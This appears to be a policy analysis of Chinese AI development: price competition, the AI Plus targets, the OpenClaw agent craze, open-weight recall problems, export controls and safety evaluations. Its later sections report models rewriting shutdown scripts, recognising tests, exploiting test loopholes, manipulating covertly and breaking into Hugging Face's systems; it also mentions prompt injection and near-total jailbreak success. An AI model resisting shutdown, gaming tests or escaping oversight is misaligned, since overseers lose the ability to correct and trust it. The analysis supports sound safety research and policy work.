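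Companies cut prices partly because computation had become cheaper. KrASIA reports that Baidu had reduced the cost of running its Wenxin model to 1% of the original, a larger fall than Alibaba's 97.5% price cut. But Alibaba's costs can't have fallen that far in the six days after ByteDance announced its prices. Cheaper computation probably made the cuts affordable, and rivalry determined their timing.

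DeepSeek has even made a good profit on each sale. According to Zhou, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the company aims to recover the cost of its equipment within ten months. At that rate, equipment that lasts five years would earn six times its cost, leaving about 83% of revenue after paying for it. The Information reported an actual gross margin of 82.9% for January to July.

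Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) cites an unnamed industry insider who said DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of electricity, which suggests a much lower margin than the reported one. The reported margin is an average that includes the months before the May price cut, so later sales may have been less profitable. Still, it is better evidence than an anonymous remark, and it counts against the idea that low prices leave DeepSeek no money for safety.

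Gross margin doesn't show how much DeepSeek spends on safety, though. The costs in Zhou's account cover computing power, networks, storage and maintenance, but not research or salaries. A company that has 83 yuan left from every 100 in revenue after these costs can hire people to look for deception in its models, or spend all the money on making the next model more capable. A company that sells at cost has to pay its safety staff with money from investors or another part of the business.

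Cheaper computation also makes testing cheaper. A typical exchange with a model now takes more than 50,000 tokens, according to an executive quoted by The Business Times. At that rate, a laboratory would need about 50 million tokens to run an agent 1,000 times and see how often it deletes failing tests. Qwen-Long's cut in input prices would have reduced the bill from 1,000 yuan to 25. The salaries of the engineers who design the tests and read the results are likely to be the larger expense, and they don't fall with the price of tokens.

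It is also unclear whether ending the price war would make AI safer. The Economic Daily commentary urges companies to stop competing on price so that they can invest more in innovation, and claims that many in other industries have already done so. If AI developers did the same, they might build more capable models sooner, unless regulators also required them to spend some of the extra profit on safety.

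Linking prices to safety would require data on how many people each developer employs on alignment, how much computing power it uses for tests, and how many days pass between the end of training and release. Safety reports at launch could supply some of these figures. The price rises of early 2026 also allow a comparison. If low prices reduce safety work, developers that raised prices should have tested their models for longer than those that didn't, after allowing for differences in the developers' size and in their models.

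The available evidence is indirect. The people who told Alvin Graylin that laboratories lack resources for testing blamed American chip restrictions, not low prices. Chinese rules also don't require regular red-teaming, as ChinAI has noted, so a company under pressure can do less of it without breaking the rules.

Remarks by Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggest that the pressure to move faster comes from more than price competition. In 2026 he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks American companies were debating. He said developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach a level at which they could feel those risks too. Thorbecke, who quotes him, thinks accelerating is the wrong answer for both China and the United States.

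## National AI targets and pressure to deploy

Price competition gives Chinese developers a reason to hurry. National targets for AI use do too, because they encourage local officials to offer developers money, customers and computing power.

### The AI Plus targets

On 26 August 2025 the State Council (2025) published its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, usually called AI Plus. Such opinions are instructions to lower levels of government, and the council addressed these to every province and ministry. They cover science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare (including schools and health care), governance, and global cooperation.

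The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, it wants China to have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy and smart society". None of these targets specifies how capable China's best model should be.

The council didn't define the penetration rate, and 70 per cent of households, of companies or of new devices sold would be very different goals. Smart devices include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables, so a province might get most of the way to the target through sales of new phones, without letting agents run anything important.

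Responsibility for meeting the targets is just as vague. The planning agency, the NDRC, coordinates the initiative, and all regions and departments must ensure "effective execution and tangible results" in a way that suits local conditions. The council did not set provincial quotas or specify penalties for falling short.

Ministries have since added their own numerical targets. The manufacturing plan that CSET translated calls for three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing, specialised models for every industrial sector, and 1,000 benchmark companies. Officials can easily show that they have met the last target because it is a count of companies.

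The council also wants protection against hallucinations, biased algorithms and the risks of "black-box" models, along with systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but it set no numerical targets for any of these. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, safety is an unmeasured task that developers must balance against the measured task of adoption.

The current five-year plan, the fifteenth, runs from 2026 to 2030, the year of the 90% target. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* describes local governments promoting AI agents under the plan as a driver of "new quality productive forces", the party's term for growth based on advanced technology. The State Council also used the term for AI Plus. The term is broad enough for a district to use it to justify subsidising almost any AI project.

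### From a national target to a local subsidy

The targets can influence local officials even without quotas. Alvin Graylin, writing with colleagues, traces every local AI policy to the four measures on which superiors reportedly judge regional leaders: jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability.

If a district pays a start-up to supply AI agents to local shops, its leaders can report a new company, jobs, tax revenue and perhaps a patent. They would have little to report on companies, jobs or tax if they instead paid the same start-up to spend three months finding out whether its agent hides its mistakes.

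Social stability is the one measure that could encourage caution. An agent that emptied residents' bank accounts, or put many of them out of work, would be a serious problem for the district's leaders. They have much less reason to worry about an agent that deceives its developer on the developer's own computers, because the public wouldn't see it.

Local governments offer developers more than cash. Graylin lists office space, limited computing resources and access to city and provincial leaders, which is often described as the most valuable of these. That access may also make it easier for a developer to get a regulator to reconsider an objection to a product, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

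### Spreading AI and pushing the frontier

AI Plus mostly aims to spread existing AI through the economy rather than to push the frontier by building models that can do things no earlier model could.

Wider use of AI multiplies ordinary failures. An agent that deletes failing tests once in every thousand jobs will do so ten times as often if companies give it ten times as many jobs. Wide use can also make models harder to correct, because officials would hesitate to switch off a model that runs most of a city's clinics. But the ability to deceive a developer comes with more capable models rather than more users, and a laboratory can build such models without outside customers.

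Rapid deployment and rapid frontier development also compete for chips. Chips being used to serve customers can't train the next model at the same time, so a push for adoption might slow frontier development in a country that is short of chips. But customers also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in kinds of progress other than advancing the frontier both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy focus.

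The State Council also wants research into new model architectures and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which developers would need to train much larger models. These frontier efforts are supporting measures, however, and have no deadlines.

This emphasis fits Matt Sheehan's view that Xi Jinping sees AI as an enabler of many industries. Sheehan told Thompson that AI Plus is China's biggest AI policy of recent years. He also said that AI is by far the technology China's leaders care about most.

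### Companies that want AGI

Some developers have different ambitions from the leadership. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors that he was committed to AGI. According to a source quoted in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), Liang said the company wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

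Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal, together with global expansion, and that on earnings calls other laboratories mention recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one. He calls himself an outlier for thinking Chinese companies take these ideas more seriously than most people believe.

Chinese developers may mean something more modest by AGI than Americans do. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. But an AI that could do all human work could also do AI research, so this definition doesn't rule out rapid self-improvement.

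In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion driven by software. She thinks these expectations reflect what each country already has, since China has factories and a shortage of chips, and the United States has the reverse. A slower route through robotics would give regulators more time. But according to Thorbecke, Qian has also argued that many in the West underestimate China's progress in self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different words for it. Thompson, for example, notes a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention.

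By November 2026, Zhipu had announced a plan for a "fully self-training" model. The phrase might mean only that a model writes and grades its own practice problems, while engineers still decide what it should learn. It might also mean that the model chooses its own training goals, runs the experiments and changes its successor. The second would be far more dangerous, because a model that had learned to cheat could pass the habit on before anyone noticed. Outsiders could tell which is meant only if Zhipu published which decisions its engineers keep.

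### The state's stake in DeepSeek

The Chinese state now owns a small part of DeepSeek. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) cites company registration records showing that a national AI industry fund held about 0.28% after the first round of outside investment. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) describes another investor's filing that implied DeepSeek was worth about 351 billion yuan, which would make the fund's stake worth just under 1 billion yuan. Earlier reports said a state chip fund was expected to lead the round, but Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan, according to Jiang.

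The state's share grew in the second round. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, cites media reports that DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan, 27% of it from state capital. The investors included the state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, and an arm of Citic Securities. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* also found powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

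According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, the partnership that holds the second-round investors' shares owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. If state investors supplied 27% of that partnership's money, they hold about 4.7% of the company through it. Adding the national fund's earlier holding brings the state total to roughly 5%. This total is an estimate because DeepSeek has not disclosed the details of either round.

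These shares don't give the state control. Liu Xiaojie reports that the second-round investors hold theirs through a partnership whose managing partner is a company 99% owned by Liang, and that the same company manages the first-round partnership. An official who wanted DeepSeek to delay a model would do better to use the state's regulatory powers.

The investment does show that Beijing's interest in AI extends beyond its use in factories and phones. A national fund and several state companies put money into a developer whose founder had told investors that he cared only about making models more intelligent. The state investors may have had ordinary commercial motives, since private investors were also eager to buy and the telecoms companies could sell DeepSeek's models to their business customers. Graylin adds that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite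 its long-term success. That expectation could free Liang from having to rush out products, or let him spend more on frontier models than customers alone would pay for.

### OpenClaw: subsidies and warnings

In early 2026 Chinese officials promoted and warned against the AI agent OpenClaw within a few weeks. OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It connects a language model to a user's files and accounts so that it can do tasks such as organising email or booking flights. It appeared in November 2025 and became one of the fastest-growing projects in the history of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Reuters' *China Tech Hubs Fund Super-Efficient One-Person Companies Using OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

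Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) describes crowds outside the headquarters of Tencent and Baidu in early March, when the companies held events to help students and fans install OpenClaw, which Chinese users nicknamed the lobster. Fortune reported that China's biggest cloud providers had all adopted OpenClaw or a spin-off, and that MiniMax and Moonshot had released their own versions.

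Local governments joined in at once, even though the industry ministry had already published a warning.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Industry ministry's vulnerability database | Warned of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions |
| 7 March | Longgang district, Shenzhen | Published draft support for agents and one-person companies |
| 9 March | Wuxi's high-tech zone | Published a similar draft, with up to 5 million yuan per project |
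| 10 March | Hefei's high-tech zone | Proposed up to 10 million yuan per project |
| 14 March | Longgang and Moonshot | Held an OpenClaw conference with free installation |
| Mid-March | CNCERT, the national computer emergency team | Warned of several kinds of attack and error |
| About a week later | Ministry of State Security | Published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" |

In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counted six districts that released nearly identical draft subsidy packages within a single week, with offers of up to 20 million yuan per recipient. Beijing and Shanghai offered no subsidies specifically for OpenClaw, though Caixin Global reported that Shanghai promoted it through a developer competition.

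The speed of the response is consistent with leaders competing on the four measures. A one-person company, whose founder uses agents instead of hiring staff, counts as a new business. The founder also has no colleague to notice when an agent sends the wrong invoice or deletes a file and reports success. Fortune reported that Longgang offered such companies grants of up to 10 million yuan, and KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* describes annual subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for businesses that bought or built OpenClaw-based agents.

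CNCERT's warning covered four dangers, according to AI Safety in China. Hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data (prompt injection). Malicious plugins and known software flaws could let attackers in. The agent could also misunderstand what its user wanted. Only this last one is close to misalignment, because the others require an attacker. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reported that CNCERT warned in June about malicious "skills", add-ons that can trick users into running cryptocurrency-mining software.

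Users of the messaging app WeChat forwarded a People's Daily report about CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. TC260 then drafted a practice guide that covers choosing a cloud service for OpenClaw and installing, configuring, using and removing it. The guide, which is advisory, deals mainly with secure installation and use, so a user could follow all of it and still have an agent that lies about its work.

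Central agencies did little to stop the subsidies. China Policy thought the agencies were tacitly allowing local experiments while worrying about cybersecurity. It also cited reports that government offices and state-owned companies had been told not to install OpenClaw on work devices. Yet Shenzhen Government Online described a "Government Lobster" already running on a government network, and its supplier expected many other departments to follow.

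A government can promote a technology and warn about its risks without contradicting itself, just as it can encourage people to buy cars and tell them to wear seatbelts. The problem is that the districts offered millions of yuan for adoption, while most of the warnings relied on users to protect themselves.

The craze didn't last. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that by September the United States had more copies of OpenClaw in use than China, which had reportedly been ahead in March. The warnings may have put people off, or the novelty may have worn off.

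### Does a country have to feel the risks?

Eric Xu has remarked that Chinese developers may need to speed up to "feel the risks". His remark plausibly recognizes that people usually take a danger more seriously after it has happened to them. A developer whose agents have never broken out of a test environment has less direct experience of the danger than OpenAI, whose agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. If trailing developers feel less danger, they will probably spend less on preventing it.

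But it doesn't follow that they should speed up. Xu himself acknowledged a need for balance, and developers can learn from a rival's accident without repeating it. TC260's Framework 3.0, for example, used industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts. Chinese developers may also soon have alarming incidents of their own. Thorbecke notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has already exploited a loophole in a test environment. If Chinese systems are only months behind, as she suggests, moving faster would mostly leave less time to prepare.

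The strongest safety argument for AI Plus is that wide use of today's systems lets people learn from failures while those failures still do little damage. The OpenClaw craze gives this argument some support. Within about four months of the agent's appearance, CNCERT was warning the public about specific weaknesses. Researchers from CAICT and two universities found a flaw in OpenClaw and published a fix. AI Safety in China predicts that the episode will considerably speed up work on agent standards, and in May regulators issued the national guidelines on agents. Without the craze, these responses might have come later, when agents were more capable.

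Wide use tends to expose failures that users can see. A shopkeeper will notice if an agent orders 500 units instead of five, but probably won't notice if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Today's agents may also be incapable of the failures that matter most in later models. Years of mostly harmless mistakes could make officials overconfident, especially once hospitals and factories depend on the agents.

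The benefit also depends on someone collecting reports of failures. The State Council wants better systems for "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" in AI applications, which could help if companies and officials understood this to mean they could report a failed trial without being punished. Hefei planned to open health care, manufacturing and city services to agent testing, and those trials would be a good place to start collecting reports. Longgang could pay its subsidies only to companies that report when an agent exceeds its permissions or gives a false account of its work, which would give its officials a reason to count failures as well as new companies.

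## Open-weight releases and the recall problem

A report that an agent hides its mistakes is most useful if someone can then repair the agent everywhere it runs. A developer can do this when it hosts the model itself, because every customer's requests go to its servers. Its engineers can block a dangerous function, restore an earlier version or take the service offline, and the change takes effect with each customer's next request.

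People who have downloaded a model's weights can run it offline. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask them to switch, but it can't replace the copies they already have. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at publication and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

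Hardware is one possible chokepoint. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). If each parameter takes half a byte, the weights come to 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. But holding them in working memory takes 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people who use K3 will therefore rely on a company with a data centre, and a government could order that company to stop running the model. Small models lack this chokepoint because they can run on a laptop.

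### A fault found a month after release

Suppose a company publishes a coding agent on 1 March. On 31 March an outside researcher finds that the agent switches off monitoring software whenever it has permission. The company repairs its own service that evening and deletes the faulty files from its Hugging Face page.

By then other people have copies. Some read the warning and install the corrected version, but others never hear about it. A bank may keep its copy on a private server with no internet connection, which protects the bank from hackers but also prevents automatic updates. A software company may have built the agent into a product with a different name, so its customers don't know they are using it.

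Modified versions take more work to repair. A hospital that fine-tuned the March version on its own records can't rely on adding the correction to its copy, because fine-tuning changed many of the weights that the correction also changes. The safest course is to start again from the corrected weights, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result.

Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. Checking each one for an hour would take one person about a century of full-time work. Many derivatives are probably abandoned experiments, and Just Security cautions that downloads alone don't show that businesses are using a model. Still, Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, so a fault in a popular one could spread widely.

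Some users won't want a corrected version of a model. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily. Someone who has trained a model to stop refusing requests is unlikely to exchange it for one that refuses again.

A recall should work better against misalignment than against misuse, because a shopkeeper will gladly replace an agent that lies about its orders, while a criminal will keep a model that writes good malware. The exceptions are the most serious cases, in which an owner may ignore a fault that harms only other people, or may not believe the warning if the agent behaves well whenever anyone watches. If the agent can also copy itself, a recall that reaches 99% of 10,000 copies still leaves 100 that could spread.

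TC260 has recognised part of the problem. Its Framework 2.0 warned that faults in an open model can pass into the products built on it, and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. Framework 3.0 describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts. A developer would find such models much harder to correct in downloaded copies than on its own servers. Both frameworks are guidance, so neither can stop a release.

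### Why companies publish and Beijing approves

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard. The following day Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reported, though he also warned about how AI was advancing.

His encouragement falls short of a promise. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* notes that neither the speech nor the announcement of WAICO, a new China-led organisation for AI cooperation, explicitly committed China to open-source models. Domestic policy does support them, as the State Council's AI Plus opinions back open-source communities and encourage universities to count students' open-source contributions towards their degrees.

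Open models also help Chinese diplomacy and industry. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all 29 founding members of WAICO, including Russia, as part of the Global South. A strong model that costs little to run appeals to them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open releases help offset China's shortage of computing power and give domestic chipmakers a model to optimise their products for.

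The companies also have commercial reasons to release their weights. Training a model is expensive, and Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) points out that a developer can't charge for downloads. But a developer that is short of chips benefits when users run the model on their own computers. A foreign bank that would never send its data to China can run the model on its own servers. Some users will later pay for the developer's hosted version because it is less trouble than running the model themselves.

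*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) treats state support as substantial but not the only cause of China's open models. Leaders of Chinese laboratories reportedly say that the government has not pressed them either to publish model weights or to withhold them. They might say so even if it had, but Alibaba's behaviour supports their account. The company publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but in 2025 it sold access to Qwen3-Max, then its largest, without publishing the weights. Officials had not yet begun the talks on export limits, so Alibaba probably withheld the weights because it wanted customers to pay for its best model.

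### From private talks to a public register

During 2026, officials and developers became more cautious about releasing the strongest models, but misalignment was not clearly the main reason for any of their steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Likely main motive |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | Officials discuss limits on exporting advanced models | Misuse and national advantage |
| September and October | Zhipu releases GLM-5.3 in stages | Unclear |
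| 16 October | Two ministries propose export controls and open a register | Misuse and national advantage |
| 24 October | Moonshot announces a model with weaker hacking skills | Misuse |

The Commerce Ministry led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The talks began in the same month that the United States temporarily blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, attributes the Chinese plans to a similar worry. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

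Two other proposals had more to do with keeping a national advantage, and neither would help anyone correct a faulty model. According to RANE's summary of the Reuters report, officials considered treating the theft or leak of proprietary model technology as a national security offence. Yang (2026), in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*, reported that they also wanted to limit foreign takeovers of advanced start-ups.

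In August, Cheung and Wang thought Beijing was moving towards a tiered system in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. A review before release would be the best available answer to the recall problem if it covered misalignment.

The draft rules that followed were looser. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to China's export control list, and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. It would also restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin (财新, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, 2026). Kimi K3 is above that limit, but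 the draft exempts models that are already open, and future open releases would qualify for automatic licences. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said companies would get these licences almost as soon as they applied.

Under these rules, a developer would need an ordinary export licence to install a restricted model on a German hospital's servers, but would get a licence almost automatically to publish the same weights worldwide. Officials who worried mainly about recall would make publication harder to license than the hospital installation, since the developer knows the hospital has the model and can send it a correction. The spokesperson's stated aim of supporting open-source innovation explains the exception better than any concern about safety.

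The spokesperson's remark about preventing technology from getting "out of control" can hardly be about machines that resist shutdown, because the same sentence covers solar panels and biomedicine. The Chinese word used, 失控, also appears in texts about losing control of AI. A later answer invokes Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control, but the danger it describes is hostile groups obtaining malware. National security also affects which models companies may export. According to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, companies could not export a model trained on what the state classifies as core data.

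The register took effect immediately. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must report its own identity and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The ministry's announcement doesn't mention safety tests. In an open release, the recipient is anyone with an internet connection, so officials learn little from the register about where the copies go.

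Concordia AI titled its brief of 29 October on the controls "not the end of open weight", and the rules support that description. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop the outflow, though it isn't doing so now. That power could become useful for safety. If applicants had to report on the form whether a model had ever resisted shutdown in tests, and officials withheld the licence until they had a satisfactory answer, the trade register would become a check on misalignment.

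### Staged releases and missing skills

Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 deals with the recall problem more directly. In a staged release, a developer limits access to a few users or to its own servers before publishing the weights, so it can repair faults while it still controls every copy. Concordia AI's brief of 10 September covered the staged release, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that anyone could download the weights by 22 October. The delay could have exposed misaligned behaviour as well as opportunities for misuse, so the order of release doesn't show which worried Zhipu more. Zhipu may also have had a commercial motive, since customers who wanted the model early had to pay for access.

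*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the text and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept the model's general coding skills. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Removing the data is a sensible precaution for a model that nobody can recall, because teaching a model a missing skill is harder than removing a refusal. But Moonshot's stated aim, not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", is modest, because it would still let the company publish a model that hacks as well as the best existing ones.

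Filtering training data in the same way would do little against deception. A developer can delete files about hacking, but a model can also learn to cheat from ordinary programming tasks in which cheating earns a higher score. Because those tasks also make the model good at programming, the developer would have to keep them, change how they are graded, and then test whether the model still cheats.

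### What outsiders can do with open weights

The best argument for open weights is that they let people outside the company find its mistakes. Casademunt and colleagues could retrain Qwen models to uncover knowledge that their normal answers left out, and CrowdStrike could run DeepSeek R1 without the company's filters. Such outside testing matters more in China than it would in a country with a strong independent inspector, and Beijing can't easily stop a researcher in London from publishing what a downloaded model did.

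玉渊谭天 makes a related argument, that safety testing has a much lower barrier to entry than training a leading model, so many more organisations can do it. That is true of many tests, though finding a fault that a model hides from its testers may take a lot of skill and computing power.

Open models can also help defenders during an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 in its response, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). Restricted models reportedly proved less useful. A hosted model may refuse to examine malicious code because the request looks like hacking, and a company under attack may not want to send the evidence to another company's servers. This is only one incident, and an attacker could use GLM-5.2 too, but a ban on open weights would remove this benefit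 to defenders.

People who have downloaded an open model can sometimes repair it themselves, even if the developer denies the fault or has gone bankrupt. A university, for example, can retrain its own copy and share the result, whereas customers of a hosted model have to wait for the developer to fix it.

The lag between closed and open models reduces the danger, but it helps less with misalignment than with misuse. Hedlin cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Defenders therefore have some months to prepare before a hacking skill reaches an open model. A tendency to deceive, however, depends on how the developer trained its model, so Kimi K3 could have a fault that no American model had months earlier.

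Outside inspection also starts late, because most researchers get the weights on the same day as everyone else. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* acknowledges that researchers can stress-test open models directly, but warns that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse. If the company in the March example had given the weights to 20 outside teams a month earlier, one of them might have found the fault before there were any other copies to recall. Beijing could require this without ending open releases, and it would delay companies by a few weeks.

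### Copies beyond Beijing's reach

Beijing can halt a service quickly, and it can also act against many of the downloaded copies inside China. Officials can tell Chinese websites to delete the files. Private copies would be hard to find, but any company that openly kept using one would risk punishment.

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, but Beijing can't order an American cloud provider or a Brazilian university to stop using them. It would have to persuade these users or ask their governments to act. Washington has the same problem with models that American companies publish, so this weakness doesn't come from party-state rule. Still, it removes much of the advantage that concentrated power is supposed to bring in an emergency.

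The new channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting incidents could carry a warning quickly, but only if Chinese officials knew about the fault and were willing to tell a rival that a celebrated Chinese model was unsafe. Even then, foreign owners would decide for themselves whether to switch off their copies.

Beijing therefore has the most power to correct a model before the developer releases its weights. Kimi K3's developer released its weights in the summer of 2026.

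## What tests of Chinese models have found

DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes resists shutdown. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model rewrote shutdown scripts, the short programs that turn it off, so that it could keep running. It did this in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Guardrails are extra protections that a company puts around a model, such as filters on its input and output.

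Concordia published the results in November 2026. DeepSeek had commissioned the work but could not change or block the findings. Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro by sending it requests and reading its answers, without looking inside the model. The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For comparison, Concordia also tested V4 Pro's April version, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

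The relevant shutdown figure depends on how someone uses the model. A business that buys access through a guarded service should expect something closer to the 12%, while a hospital that downloads the weights and adds no protection of its own is using the model with the 40% figure. Neither figure is a forecast for ordinary work, because testers design these cases to find out whether a model will resist, but 12% is still a high failure rate for an off switch.

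V4 Pro also frequently recognised that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown cases, and Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting those cases. The true figure could be higher or lower than 40%, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the scenario as fictional and rewrite a script that it would leave alone in a working data centre. A tester could reduce this uncertainty by giving the model the same task in more and less realistic settings and comparing how often it interferes.

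### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Tests of AI models measure ability, tendency and safeguards. Ability is what a model can do when it tries, such as copying itself to another computer. Tendency is what it does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Safeguards stop it from helping a person who asks for something harmful. Misalignment mainly concerns tendency, but ability determines how much damage a misaligned model can do.

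Concordia found that V4 Pro was poor at copying itself, improving itself and acting covertly over long periods. In all five areas, its dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open models. Yet it often interfered with its own shutdown. V4 Pro would probably fail now at most of what it might attempt, but DeepSeek plans to make its models more intelligent, and as it succeeds, limited ability will offer less protection.

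Suppose two models each try to escape from a test environment in 30 of 100 runs. The stronger model succeeds 20 times and the weaker one twice. A tester who counts successful escapes will rate the weaker model ten times safer, though both try equally often. If the weaker model's developer later builds a model as capable as the stronger one, the count will rise from two to 20 even if the company hasn't changed how it trains its models to behave.

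Weakness can also make a model look worse, because clumsy deception is caught more often. Concordia found that the August version's attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's. A tester who counts only the attempts that someone notices could conclude that the more skilful deceiver is more honest.

V4 Pro's safeguards were weak against determined attackers. In Concordia's tests, which scored safety out of 100, attacks that adapted to the model's defences cut its score by roughly 40 to 65 points, depending on the area. Guardrails raised scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

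DeepSeek did even worse in an earlier test by the American research group FAR.AI. *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past V4 Pro's built-in safeguards in 98–100% of attempts in every area tested, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. One publicly known method that FAR.AI used had worked on the previous model and still worked without any changes, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed the flaw before releasing its new flagship.

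These attacks test misuse, so they bear on misalignment only indirectly, by showing how easily an attacker can override behaviour that DeepSeek trained into the model. Training against deception may be no harder to override, but nobody can infer that from a test about weapons.

### Is safety improving?

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which compares models from leading developers worldwide over time. Its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In the report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that loss-of-control safety was stagnating while misuse safeguards improved. In August it reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

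A risk index can rise because models have become more capable, because they behave worse, or because the testers have changed the tests. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the monitor on 19 July, less than a month before the August report, so new methods may account for part of the rise. More capable models are another likely cause, as Moonshot had released Kimi K3 three days before the launch.

Concordia judged the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. It also much more often avoided persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less often than the other models did. This is consistent with the stagnation Concordia reported in May, because that report covered the months before V4 Pro came out.

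In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 coding models and judged one to have controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. It deserves credit for reporting such poor results for an industry that its own ministry promotes.

However, a single grade doesn't show whether a model wrote insecure code by accident, helped criminals or cheated on its task, and only cheating would be misalignment. And because CAICT usually doesn't name the products, a bank can't avoid the two worst models, and their developers won't lose any customers.

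### Government tests of ability

American and British officials have focused on what Chinese models can do. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026).

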